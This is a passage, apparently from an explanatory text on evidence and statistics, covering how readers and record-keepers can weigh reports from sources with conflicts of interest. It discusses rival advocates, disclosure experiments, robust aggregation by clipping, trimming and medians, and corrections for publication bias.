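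Rivals may also look harder for evidence than a neutral investigator would. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes a 1999 model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which an employer hires people to gather evidence, which takes effort. The employer can't see how hard anyone works and can only make pay depend on the final decision. Two advocates for opposite sides then either produce more information than one neutral investigator or cost the employer less. A single investigator who will earn a bonus if the decision changes, and has found a good reason to change it, doesn't want to find an equally good reason against, because the two would cancel out. An advocate for the other side earns a bonus by finding that opposing reason.

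Some of the apparent advantage of rivals may come from having two of them. Gentzkow and Kamenica also cite a 1998 model by Shin in which two opposed advocates always provide more information than one neutral investigator, but each advocate makes an independent observation, so the pair start with twice as much evidence as the investigator. These models leave out how taking a side can change an advocate's own judgment. The forensic experts and debaters in the earlier experiments shifted their judgments towards the side they were on, so hearing both sides is safer for facts that a reader can check than for expert opinions.

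Competition can even reduce how much information is revealed. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that works well for 20% of patients. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can offer a test that shows every patient whether its drug will work well for them. The table gives each company's share of all patients.

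| | Company B offers no test | Company B offers a test |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A offers no test** | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| **Company A offers a test** | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Both companies would sell more if both offered tests, because the cautious patients never buy without one. But each company does better by not offering a test, whatever the other does, since most patients would learn that its drug won't work for them and many would switch to the rival. So neither offers one, though they would offer both if they colluded. If each company can test its competitor's drug, each wants to expose the other's failures, and full disclosure becomes a possible outcome.

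Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition leaves readers with at least as much information as collusion would if each advocate, acting alone, can add any information that all the advocates could provide together. When that condition fails, competition leaves them with less for some combinations of the advocates' interests. Head-to-head drug trials come closer to meeting the condition than placebo trials do because a company can test its rival's product, but it still can't publish the results in its rival's private files.

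The theorem also assumes that information costs nothing, that the advocates disclose at the same time, and that nobody can hide a rival's evidence among useless messages. If information is expensive, each advocate may wait for another to pay for it. If they disclose in turn, one may withhold a helpful fact for fear that the others will respond with more damaging ones.

Consulting more people helps even less when readers can't check what they're told. Thordal-Le Quement models a reader who pays to consult one expert after another, without knowing which are unbiased and which want to push the decision upwards. The biased experts imitate the unbiased ones so that the reader will stop asking. The reader can be worse off when there are more experts, when consulting them is cheaper, or even when more of them are trustworthy, because each change can make individual experts' advice less informative.

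Even well-informed rivals with checkable evidence may all want to hide the same fact. If every drug of a certain type causes the same side effect, no company that makes one gains by revealing it. The companies may compete over whose drug works best, but a reader who hears from all of them may never learn about the side effect.

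## Does disclosing the stake let readers correct for it?

A reader who can't hear from a rival can at least learn who paid for the report. Nearly all medical journals ask authors to declare their funding and financial ties, and a US law requires drug and device companies to disclose their payments to doctors. The hope is that readers who know about a stake will discount the report appropriately, and that researchers who expect the discount will be choosier about whose money they take.

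The alternative to disclosure is a ban, which has proved hard to maintain. Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023), in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, recount that the New England Journal of Medicine and The Lancet once refused reviews or editorials by authors with relevant financial ties. The US Food and Drug Administration barred doctors with ties to drug companies from the committees that advise it on approvals. All three later relented because they struggled to find qualified people without ties.

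### Should the source count at all?

Some scientists think that disclosure invites prejudice. Rothman (1993), in *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science*, likened it to the anti-communist purges of 1950s America, when a person's associations counted as evidence of guilt. The cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum made a similar case in three 2015 essays in the New England Journal of Medicine. According to The New Republic's summary, she argued that a tie to industry doesn't show that a researcher is biased, and that prejudice against such ties slows research by discouraging people from working with companies.

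*Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* replies to Rosenbaum that rules on conflicts of interest address a risk of bias and don't assume that most researchers are biased. Many researchers with ties no doubt report what they would have reported anyway, and a discount is unfair to them. But the reader can't tell who they are, so has to discount every report by the average bias for the group.

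A trial's data mean the same thing whoever paid for them, which is a better argument for ignoring the source. It would be decisive if readers had the complete data from every trial and could redo the analysis, but they usually have only a paper or its abstract. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* lists some things they can't see, such as withheld data, unpublished trials and ghostwriters. If these are more common when a company pays, the funder's name is evidence about what readers can't see. The post adds that examples of misconduct by companies don't establish how much to discount the results they fund.

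### How far trust falls

Barrios and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American adults and two groups of academic economists, one drawn from the profession's most selective networks. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings, most in economics, and rated how much they believed each one. The researchers then revealed a conflict of interest, chosen at random from several versions, and asked how it affected the person's trust.

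Trust fell by 28% on average. For the economics findings alone, it fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among the selective group. The size of the drop varied greatly with the kind of conflict.

| What readers learned about the study | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| An interested company paid the author a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| An interested company paid the author a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
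| The author had already written a book arguing for the same conclusion | −12% |
| The data were a company's private property, and the result suited the industry | −27% |
| The data were a company's private property, and the result didn't suit the industry | −13% |
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper before its release | −52% |
| The company that supplied the data had waived that right | +12% |

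Multiplying the fee by a hundred lowered trust in the author by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues think this fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that researchers sell their results. That interpretation is consistent with the experiment in which agents' valuations favoured their clients however the agents were paid. But the survey measures only what readers believe about bias. Each reader also saw only one fee, so those shown $10,000 may not have thought it small.

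The percentages also depend on how the researchers translated words into numbers. They counted "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20% and "seriously" less as 50%. When they had a language model assign the numbers instead, it gave 50% and 75%, which would make every discount larger. The comparisons between conflicts of interest are therefore more reliable than the overall size of the discounts.

The survey also told people it was about conflicts of interest, then showed them one and asked whether they had changed their minds, so some may have reported less trust because they thought they were expected to. In January 2026 the researchers added an experiment to the study's registration, *Norms and Practices in the Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest* (AEA RCT Registry, 2023). Each participant reads a single description, with or without a conflict, and the researchers compare the average trust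 of the two groups. They planned to recruit 20,878 people by March 2026. The registry entry gives no results.

### Is the discount the right size?

The 28% understates how much less people value a conflicted paper, because they already suspected that some authors had conflicts. Let N be the probability that readers would give a finding if they knew the author had no conflict, and B the probability if they knew the author had one. Before the disclosure, they expect a fraction λ of papers to have conflicts, so their belief is λB + (1 − λ)N. The fall in trust, r, compares B with this average. The discount that Barrios and colleagues want compares B with N, and solving for it gives:

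discount = 1 − B/N = r / [1 − λ(1 − r)]

The study found potential conflicts in 39% of the articles that the American Economic Review published from 2019 to 2023. With r = 0.28 and λ = 0.39, the discount also happens to be 39%. For papers whose data supplier could review them first, the discount is 58%.

Cutting the probability by a fixed percentage can't be right for every hypothesis, though. Suppose a study has the usual false positive rate of 0.05 and power of 0.8, and a bias probability, u, of 0.13, the rough figure from the psychiatric drug trials. The conflict then lowers the log-likelihood ratio of a favourable report by 1.7 bits, whatever the reader believed before. The table shows the effect on the probability.

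| Prior odds | Probability after an unconflicted report | Probability after a conflicted report | Correct discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 94% | 83% | 12% |
| 1 to 4 | 80% | 54% | 32% |
| 1 to 10 | 62% | 32% | 48% |
| 1 to 100 | 14% | 5% | 67% |

A 39% discount would be correct for prior odds of about 1 to 6, but it is far too large if the reported claim was already likely and too small if it was surprising. Readers would do better to subtract bits from the reported log-likelihood ratio than to reduce their trust by a percentage.

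Barrios and colleagues did their own check of whether readers discount by the right amount, using the studies of quantitative easing. Assuming even prior odds and a u of 0.5, they calculated that trust should fall by 16% when readers learn that the authors work for a central bank. In the survey, trust fell by 14.5% for the nearest equivalent, an author who had been an expert witness for the government. But their u of 0.5 is only the difference between central bankers' and academics' shares of significant results. Under Ioannidis's definition, those shares give a u of 1, and trust should fall by 26%. The match between 16% and 14.5% is therefore weak evidence that readers discount correctly.

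Readers also discount the wrong reports. If a stake biases reports only towards favourable results, an unfavourable report should keep its full value, yet trust fell by 13% when a company's data led to a result the industry wouldn't like. Some of that drop may be reasonable distrust of data that nobody else can check.

Economists' trust in a paper fell less over a conflict of interest when the paper was in their own specialty. When an author had taken a $1 million fee from a company that used the trading strategy under study, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and 36% among specialists in industrial organisation, who study competition between firms. When an author writing about supermarket mergers had been a well-paid witness for a company in a similar case, trust fell by 39% among financial economists and 23% among industrial organisation specialists. Specialists didn't trust the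 findings less to begin with, as they should have if they reacted less because they already expected conflicts in their field. The people best able to judge a paper may therefore lose the least trust in it when they learn of a conflict.

Readers can't discount for a stake that authors don't declare. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* found 116 authors with relevant payments from industry. Of these, 77% declared all their payments and 13% declared none. Among the economists in Barrios and colleagues' survey, 78% said that their own past disclosures had been adequate, but only 2% gave an unqualified yes when asked about economists in general. Distrust of disclosures also affects honest authors. An author whose data supplier has waived its right of review could gain trust by saying so, but only if readers believe it.

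### What readers do when nobody points at the conflict

In 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American internists three abstracts each of invented drug trials, varying each trial's quality and funding source. According to MDedge, doctors were 32% less likely to say they would prescribe a drug if the abstract named a company as the funder than if it named no funder. That gap was nearly as large as the 36% gap between trials of low and medium quality. Doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after one funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

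The doctors marked down good and bad industry trials by similar amounts. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues found this worrying and thought a trial's rigour should be the main guide to its credibility. An editorial in the same issue of the New England Journal of Medicine was titled "Believe the data". *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), on the journal's blog, sided with the doctors on the grounds that readers can't see every choice behind a published trial.

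Whether the doctors were too hard on the good trials depends on whether rigour reduces u. If it doesn't, they were too easy on those trials, because the same u removes more bits from a strong study than from a weak one. Some evidence suggests that rigour does reduce u. When Barrios and colleagues combined 53 medical papers on industry ties, the odds of a favourable result were 22 times as high with a tie in observational studies, but only 1.26 times as high in randomised trials. If half of independent studies are favourable, u is about 0.9 for observational studies and 0.12 for randomised trials. Companies may also fund better drugs, so these figures may not reflect bias alone. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that doctors who apply the same discount to every study penalise rigorous trials too much and weak ones too little.

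Kesselheim's doctors knew that the experiment was about funding. Two similar experiments didn't tell participants this and found little effect. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent 395 Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented antipsychotic. The psychiatrists rated the abstract's credibility at an average of 4.64 out of 10 when it declared company funding and 4.76 when it didn't. The confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about half a point. Yet the same psychiatrists afterwards rated their agreement that a drug company can influence a study's results at an average of 8 out of 10.

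The psychiatrists rated the abstract 0.8 points less credible when the new drug beat the old one. That is sensible, since journals publish too many successes. But the penalty was the same with and without company funding, and it ought to be larger when the funder wanted a success.

*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) tested disclosure on 354 French general practitioners, using 75 real abstracts from industry trials that had been disguised and translated. Compared with no disclosure, confidence was 0.2 points out of 10 higher when the abstract named the funder and 0.4 points lower when it also disclosed the authors' ties, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment could detect only a large effect, so a drop of one point remains possible.

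Peer reviewers have more reason to pay attention, because their job is to find faults. *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, 2019) describes a trial at the Annals of Emergency Medicine in which 885 reviewers assessed 1,480 real manuscripts. A random half of the reviewers saw the authors' full conflict-of-interest declarations. Leuz and colleagues note that seeing the declarations had no effect on the reviews.

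Leuz and colleagues checked whether articles with declared conflicts of interest are cited less, using more than 17,000 articles from seven medical journals between 1988 and 2008. Those articles received over two and a half times as many citations as the others, probably because companies seek out productive researchers and pay for important trials. Adjusting for the quality of articles and authors shrank the gap but didn't remove it.

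They therefore made two comparisons that hold quality more nearly constant. The first used a digest that picks important new research for family doctors. Experts nominate articles and then choose which to recommend. Nominated articles with declared conflicts were between 7% and 16.5% less likely to be recommended, depending on the adjustments. The second used the years around 2001, when many journals tightened their rules. After an author first declared a conflict, citations to an article the author had already published fell by up to 7% relative to an article by a similar author who had declared no conflict.

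These discounts are much smaller than 39%, but they measure something else. A committee might leave out a conflicted article only when the decision is close, and the 7% is a spillover onto papers that carried no declaration. Barrios and colleagues add that committee members may hesitate to offend influential authors. In *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, citations fell more for lesser-known researchers than for prominent ones. Readers may have better reasons to trust a familiar name, but the formula for u gives no reason to think that fame protects against bias.

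### When disclosure makes advice worse

Having to disclose a stake may change what a reporter reports, as well as how readers react to it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in 2005 with jars of coins. An adviser saw a jar and advised a guesser, who earned more for guessing its value accurately. Some advisers earned more if the guesser guessed high.

Deck and Tracy summarise the results in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. Advisers with this conflict of interest exaggerated the value, and did so far more when listeners knew about the conflict. Listeners expected some exaggeration but badly underestimated it, so disclosure left them worse off. Cain and colleagues suggested that a warning gives advisers a "moral license" because they feel that listeners who know what to expect are responsible for looking after themselves.

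Better-informed listeners could have avoided being misled, but they couldn't have recovered what the advisers no longer told them. Suppose disclosure raises u from 0.1 to 0.3. A favourable report from our usual study is then worth 1.4 bits instead of 2.5, even to a reader who knows the new u exactly.

Those advisers had no reputation to lose. Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reputation in an experiment with 72 people, half of them advisers. Clients chose between two advisers, used the chosen adviser's advice to pick one of two jars, and then rated the adviser from one to five stars, which later clients could see. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client and another 50 cents if the client picked jar A. Advisers showed no systematic bias towards jar A when clients didn't know about the 50 cents. When clients did know, advisers overstated jar A's value, and clients didn't fully correct for the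 overstatement.

Deck and Tracy conclude that reputation deals with conflicts of interest but disclosure doesn't. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 18 advisers in each condition. Clients in the experiment also immediately learned the exact value of the jar they chose, while patients and journal readers seldom get such prompt feedback.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Deck and Tracy cite a study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug, both generic and branded. They also cite research in which state laws requiring public disclosure were associated with smaller payments to doctors who received under $100 and larger payments to the rest. In other work they cite, telling patients about their doctors' financial ties changed neither their trust nor whether they kept appointments. None of these studies measured whether researchers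 slant papers more after declaring a conflict. Researchers have less room to exaggerate the results of a finished trial than advisers have in the coin-jar experiment, but they have plenty of room to slant the choices that come before those results.

### Publishing how many, but not who

A disclosure rule could tell readers about a panel's stakes without giving each member an excuse. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, model a panel of experts who each give a yes-or-no opinion under their own names, for example on whether a drug is safe. Every expert has a tie that favours one answer, and an auditor knows which. Once the experts have submitted their opinions, the auditor publishes one of three things:

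- nothing about the ties
- each expert's tie, by name
- only the number of ties on each side

The truth comes out later, and each expert gains or loses a reputation for competence.

Readers lose no information if the disclosure gives only the number of experts with ties on each side. Suppose one of three experts has a tie that favours yes and the other two have ties that favour no. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and reports that evidence only some of the time when it contradicts the tie. Two say yes and one says no.

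If the expert with the yes tie said yes, that opinion and the no both match the experts' ties. They are equally weak evidence in opposite directions, so they cancel. The other yes went against a tie, so it must reflect real evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, which is worth 1.2 bits. If the expert with the yes tie said no, all three opinions went against their ties. Each is worth 1.2 bits, two for yes and one for no. The total is 1.2 bits for yes in both cases, so the reader doesn't need to know which one occurred.

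Lukyanov and Salakhov prove this for panels of any size, provided ties on either side distort opinions in the same way. When they don't, the names can matter. In one of their examples, the same opinions and count are worth −0.9 bits or 1.7 bits depending on who has which tie.

The three rules differ in how they reward honesty. An expert who reports evidence that goes against the tie suffers privately, for example by displeasing a sponsor, but hopes to make up for this by looking competent when the truth comes out. Publishing names weakens that incentive by giving experts an excuse they lack under secrecy. If an expert with a known tie follows it and turns out to be wrong, observers blame the tie and think only slightly less of the expert's ability.

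When experts rarely go against their ties and the panel is large, the reputational rewards for doing so under naming, secrecy and the count are in the ratio 1 to 4 to 5. The count can produce a larger reward than secrecy because it can show that some of the panel went against their ties. If seven of twenty experts have ties that favour yes but nine say yes, at least two must have done so. Observers don't know which ones, so they have to reconsider everyone who said yes.

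This takes a fairly large panel. With three experts, the reward under the count is only 0.58 times the reward under secrecy. It overtakes the reward under secrecy at ten experts and reaches 1.2 times that reward with fifty. For some values of the costs and rewards, only the count, of the three rules, leads any expert to report unwelcome evidence. Even then, the panel may settle into everybody following their ties.

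The ratios come from a model in which the truth eventually becomes known, experts don't know how able they are, and experts' ties are equally likely to favour either side. The auditor must also be able to keep the names secret, which would be hard with American doctors because their payments from drug companies are already on a public website. With a single expert, publishing the count is the same as publishing the name, so the scheme doesn't help someone reading a single paper by one author.

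## How can a shared record combine reports it does not fully trust?

Suppose someone keeps a shared record of evidence on a question, as the editor of a medical review does, and has to combine many people's reports into one number. The keeper can choose how to combine the reports but can't change what the reporters gain or lose. Adding up the stated log-likelihood ratios is the right method if every report is sound. But a log-likelihood ratio has no upper limit, so one extreme report can outweigh all the others.

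### Clipping

Five laboratories with separate data report +4, +4, +4, −1 and +12 bits. The sum is 23 bits, and more than half of it comes from the last laboratory. If that laboratory had reported −12 instead, its report would have cancelled the three reports of +4, and the sum would be −1.

*A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) proposed clipping each likelihood ratio, that is, limiting it to a fixed interval, before multiplying. The table uses limits of 3 bits in either direction.

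| Fifth report | Plain sum | Sum after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| +12 bits | 23 | 11 |
| +40 bits | 51 | 11 |
| −12 bits | −1 | 5 |

The limit is 3 bits because a biased reporter might send a favourable report whatever the truth. If the chance of that is one in eight, the report's likelihood ratio can't exceed 8, or 3 bits.

Huber's theorem assumes two hypotheses that each give exact probabilities for the data, but lets a fraction ε of the data come from anywhere, including from an opponent who wants the test to fail. Huber proved that the test with the best worst case clips each likelihood ratio at an upper and a lower limit. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) restates the equations for these limits, which depend on ε and the two hypotheses.

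Our usual study has a false positive rate of 0.05 and power of 0.8. Suppose ε is one in eight. If the hypothesis is false, the worst corruption replaces an eighth of the results with favourable ones, which raises the share of favourable reports from 5% to 16.9%. If the hypothesis is true, the worst corruption replaces an eighth with unfavourable ones, which lowers the share from 80% to 70%. The upper limit is the ratio of 70% to 16.9%, about 4.1, or 2.1 bits. Ioannidis's formula gives 2.3 bits for the same study because it assumes that bias only produces favourable reports, whereas Huber's limit also allows for people who bury true effects. For any pair of hypotheses, Huber's upper limit is at most (1 − ε)/ε, which is 7 here, or 2.8 bits, so 3 bits is slightly too generous.

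Clipping also preserves the bound on false evidence from repeated testing. In this example, the clipped ratio averages exactly 1 under the worst corruption of a false hypothesis, so the argument about a gambler in a fair game still applies. Saha and Ramdas prove that the bound holds even if the opponent chooses each corruption after seeing all the earlier data.

However, clipping also discards sound evidence. If the fifth laboratory really had 12 bits, the record has lost 9 of them. The keeper must clip each source's total rather than each report, because otherwise a laboratory could get all 12 bits counted by splitting them into four reports of 3. The original figures are still worth keeping because, as Huber points out, the discordant few may be the best guide to what is wrong with the model.

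The theorem also assumes a limit on the chance of corruption for each report separately, whatever happened to the reports before it. If the one-in-eight chance is instead that a single bias produced all five reports, they are worth at most 3 bits together, so a total of 11 bits is far too high.

### Trimming

Some sports drop the judges' highest and lowest scores and average the rest. Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, show when this is the best possible rule. In their model, n experts each answer a yes-or-no question. The honest experts are all equally accurate, but their mistakes may be correlated in any way. Up to k experts are adversaries, who know the true answer and everyone else's report, and can collude.

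The keeper sees only the number of yeses and turns it into a probability. The keeper's loss is the distance between that probability and the truth, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Guo and Kong compare this loss with that of someone who knows which experts are honest and how their mistakes are correlated. They find that the truncated mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest, minimizes the largest possible gap between the two losses.

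Suppose ten of 100 experts are adversaries, and the honest ones are right 80% of the time. If the true answer is yes, 72 of the 90 honest experts say yes, and the adversaries all say no. A plain average gives 72% yes. Dropping ten yeses and ten noes leaves 62 yeses out of 80, or 77.5%. The improvement is modest, but no other rule has a better worst case.

The proof constructs a case in which every rule does at least this badly, then shows that the truncated mean never does worse. A small example from the paper shows how such a case works. Five honest experts are each right 60% of the time. When the answer is yes, either one or all five of them say yes, with equal probability. When the answer is no, either none or four say yes, again with equal probability. One adversary joins them and says yes only when the answer is no, so the keeper sees either one yes or five, equally often, whatever the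 answer is. The reports are therefore useless to the keeper, although anyone who could ignore the adversary would know the answer every time.

This example is exactly at the limit of what the method can tolerate. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, correct reports from honest experts must make up at least half of all reports. The method can therefore tolerate up to 37.5% adversaries if honest experts are right 80% of the time, but only one in six if they are right 60% of the time. With more adversaries than that, the best rule is to ignore the reports. The keeper must also know k, and the loss grows roughly in proportion to the error in guessing it.

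Guo and Kong's negative results matter more for a record of likelihood ratios, because they cover experts who report numbers. Suppose the true answer is yes. One honest expert knows this and reports 100%, the other honest experts know nothing and report 50%, and a single adversary reports 0%. If the true answer were no, the informed expert would report 0% and the adversary could report 100%, so the keeper would see the same set of numbers. The keeper therefore can't do better than answering 50%. Trimming the extreme reports wouldn't help, because it would remove the only informed expert's report.

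A truncated mean also estimates the typical report rather than the total evidence. Applied to the five laboratories, it drops −1 and +12 and gives 4 bits, and it would still give 4 bits if fifty laboratories had each reported 4. That is sensible if the fifty reports are opinions about the same data, but if they come from separate experiments, it discards almost all of the evidence, which sums to 200 bits.

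### Rules that exaggeration can't move

The median of the five reports is also 4 bits, and it would be the same if the laboratory that reported 12 had reported 5 or 500 instead. Laraki and Varloot (2021) study rules with this property in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*. They were motivated partly by the record of conflicts of interest on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, whose recommendations the agency follows about 70% of the time.

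They build on a theorem by Moulin. Suppose each reporter has a favourite final answer between 0 and 1 and, given two answers on the same side of it, never prefers the further one. Moulin found every rule that treats reporters equally and never rewards them for misstating their favourite. Each such rule takes the median of the n reports and n + 1 numbers that the keeper fixes in advance, which Moulin calls phantom voters.

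The keeper can use the phantoms to set how much a minority counts. If three experts report 0% and two report 100%, the plain median is 0%. Adding phantoms at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% moves the median to 40%, which is the share of experts who said 100%. An expert whose report is already above the result still can't raise the result by reporting a higher number. Laraki and Varloot extend such rules to forecasts over a whole scale, such as the size of a volcanic eruption, by combining the experts' probabilities at every threshold.

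The theorem is weaker than it seems, because the answer a reporter wants may differ from the one it believes. A sponsor that wants the record to show 100% will report 100%, even if it believes a lower figure. A reporter whose honest figure is already above the median can't raise the result by exaggerating, but one whose honest figure is below the median can raise it by reporting a figure above it. If the honest reports are −1, −1, 2, 4 and 4 bits, the median is 2. One of the laboratories with −1 can make it 4 by reporting 12. A single false report can move the median only as far as the next report, which is a small distance when many honest reporters roughly agree.

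### Judging each study

These rules use only the numbers, but a medical reviewer can also read how each study was done and estimate how much its methods might have biased the result.

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, did this for eight studies of anti-D injections, which are meant to stop pregnant women with Rhesus negative blood from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one study was a randomised trial, and many compared treated women with women from earlier years. The paper's four authors acted as assessors and agreed on a checklist of each study's faults. Each then answered questions alone, such as how large an effect a given fault might produce if the injections did nothing. They gave each answer as a range they thought twice as likely to contain the true value as not.

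The centre of each range determines how far to shift the study's result, and the width determines how much uncertainty to add, so a study with serious faults counts for less. Before adjustment, the pooled odds ratio was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.46), meaning that the injections cut the odds of developing antibodies by 72%. After adjustment, it was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The estimate changed little because some faults had exaggerated the benefit and others had hidden part of it, but its variance almost tripled. On a normal approximation, the largest log-likelihood ratio favouring any effect size over no effect fell from about 18 bits to 8.

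This takes several hours per study, and the answers are opinions, though some evidence can guide them. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* cites an analysis of 228 meta-analyses in which poor randomisation and lack of blinding exaggerated effects by about 10% on average. *A robust Bayesian bias‐adjusted random effects model for consideration of uncertainty* (Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues, 2022) proposes using bounds on the probabilities when assessors can't agree on a distribution for the bias. Turner's checklists have no item on who paid for the study, so a stake could enter only through the item for other suspected biases. Turner and colleagues also treat the biases in different studies as independent, though they think these are probably positively correlated, in which case even the tripled variance is too small.

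### Leaving studies out

Excluding a study is equivalent to clipping its log-likelihood ratio at 0 bits. The UK's National Institute for Clinical Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, had relied mainly on two of the anti-D studies because their doses and patients best matched British practice. Those two gave an odds ratio of 0.37 (0.21 to 0.65). On the logarithmic scale, that interval is narrower than the adjusted interval from all eight studies, even though it uses less data, because the calculation treats the two studies as perfect. Turner's adjustments had the greatest effect on these same two studies.

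That exclusion was about relevance, but a rule against conflicted studies has the same weakness and can discard even more information. In Oostrom's psychiatric data, only 11% of the trials had no sponsored arm. At the rough bias probability of 0.13 from those trials, exclusion discards 2.3 bits from each favourable sponsored report and the full −2.2 bits from each unfavourable one. Exclusion makes more sense if the sponsored studies may all share one bias, since extra favourable reports then add little, or if nobody can estimate the bias even roughly.

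### Inferring what is missing

Selection models are designed to correct for unpublished results by estimating how likely each kind of result is to be published. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, give two ways to estimate these probabilities.

One method for detecting selective publication compares original studies with exact repeats of them. If journals published everything, an original result of 3 with a repeat of 1 would be as common as an original result of 1 with a repeat of 3. If the larger result comes first much more often, publication must favour large results. A second method needs only the original studies. Imprecise studies should show the same effects as precise ones with more random scatter, so gaps in the scatter suggest missing results. This assumes that researchers don't systematically run smaller studies where the true effects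 are larger.

Andrews and Kasy applied the first method to 18 laboratory experiments in economics that another team had repeated. They estimated that insignificant results were only 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones, though that figure also reflects the replicators' choice of each paper's most important significant finding. After correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, compared with two before. They also applied the method to about a thousand estimates from 37 studies of minimum wages. The average estimated job loss from a 10% rise in the minimum wage was 0.41% before correction and 0.18% after.

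Their model leads to a simple correction for a log-likelihood ratio. Selection multiplies the probability of seeing a particular result by its chance of publication, which is the same under both hypotheses and cancels. What remains is the difference in how often studies get published at all:

corrected ratio = stated ratio × P(published | false) / P(published | true)

For our usual study and the 2.9% figure, the relative chance of publication is 0.05 + 0.029 × 0.95, or 0.078, if the hypothesis is false, and 0.806 if it is true. The correction is −3.4 bits, which lowers a published favourable result from 4 bits to 0.6 and a published unfavourable one from −2.2 bits to −5.6. These figures apply to a reader who takes for granted that some study would appear and doesn't know how many others didn't.

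The correction depends on the selection model being right, and there are many to choose from. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis*, combine several instead of picking one. Their models differ in whether they include a real effect, publication bias, and differences among the true effects. Each model is weighted by how well it predicted the data. The result is a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio averaged over the models and the possible values of their unknown quantities.

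They tried the method on nine experiments from 2011 in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people could sense the future. An earlier version, whose selection models assumed that journals favour significant results in either direction, gave a Bayes factor of 98 for precognition, or 6.6 bits. Adding models in which journals favour only results in the hoped-for direction reduced it to 1.9, or 0.9 bits. The full method has 36 models, including some that use the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) finds that the full method's Bayes factor stays near or below 1 under a range of assumptions about the size of the effect.

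As with Gloria Stewart's cards, the evidence looked strong until the analysis included the right rival explanation. But nearly 6 bits of evidence depended on which selection models the analysts included, so the keeper of a record needs to choose those models before seeing the results.

### Do the corrections recover the truth?

Andrews and Kasy's corrected estimates matched large replications of the economics experiments fairly well. In 73 psychology studies, they matched the replications fairly well when the original result was weak, but less well when it was strong. The correction reduced the number of significant results in the psychology studies from 62 to 28.

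Bartoš and colleagues warn that selection models do well in simulations partly because the simulated journals behave exactly as the models assume. On real data, selection models often correct too little, and methods that extrapolate from small studies to large ones often do better, but these can fail in other conditions. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) concludes that averaging over both kinds of method gives a lower mean squared error than either kind alone. It also reports less bias than extrapolation alone, but doesn't claim less bias than selection models.

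A correction should also leave sound evidence unchanged. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) looked at a project whose laboratories had registered their replications in advance, so unwelcome results could not go unreported. For a classic experiment on how wording affects choices, the averaging method found moderate evidence against publication bias. But in three of 27 other sets of replications, it found moderate evidence of a bias that wasn't there.

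Treating several results from one paper as independent also overstates the evidence. Bartoš, Maier and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis*, cite a review of 1,000 meta-analyses in which 57% included more than one effect per study. The multilevel version of their method accounts for the dependence between effects from the same study and outperforms the older version in simulations with such data, though it still assumes that selection acts on single estimates and not on whole studies.

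### When every source leans the same way

A bias that shifts every result by the same amount leaves no trace in the data, unlike publication bias, which removes some results and keeps others. Suppose each study measures the true effect θ plus a shared bias b plus its own random error. The average then estimates θ + b, and the keeper can't separate the two using the data. An effect of 0.3 with no bias produces the same results as no effect with a bias of 0.3. Clipping, trimming and medians all fail here because no report stands out. The averaging method, too, can only find evidence for the kinds of bias included in its models, and *Quantifying Evidential Rigor in Meta-Analytic Corpora* (2026) cautions that this doesn't diagnose every possible bias.

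The keeper can still allow for a shared bias, but must estimate its size from evidence other than the reports being combined. Suppose twenty studies each have a standard error of 0.2, and assessors think each might have a bias of about 0.1 in either direction. If the biases are independent, the pooled standard error is 0.05. If all the studies share one bias, it is 0.11, and adding more studies of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.1. The keeper needs some results from people who don't share the bias, or tests of the same reporters on questions whose answers are already known.

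## Do advance registration and independent payment reduce the bias?

Nobody can subtract a shared bias without knowing its size, so it would be better to keep the bias out of the reports. One way is to make reporters commit themselves before they know the results. Another is to stop the party with the stake from choosing and paying the reporter.

### Commitments made before the results

The researcher with twenty patients could choose among four defensible figures after seeing the results, or leave the whole study unpublished. Several kinds of advance commitment limit this freedom, but each leaves some of it in place.

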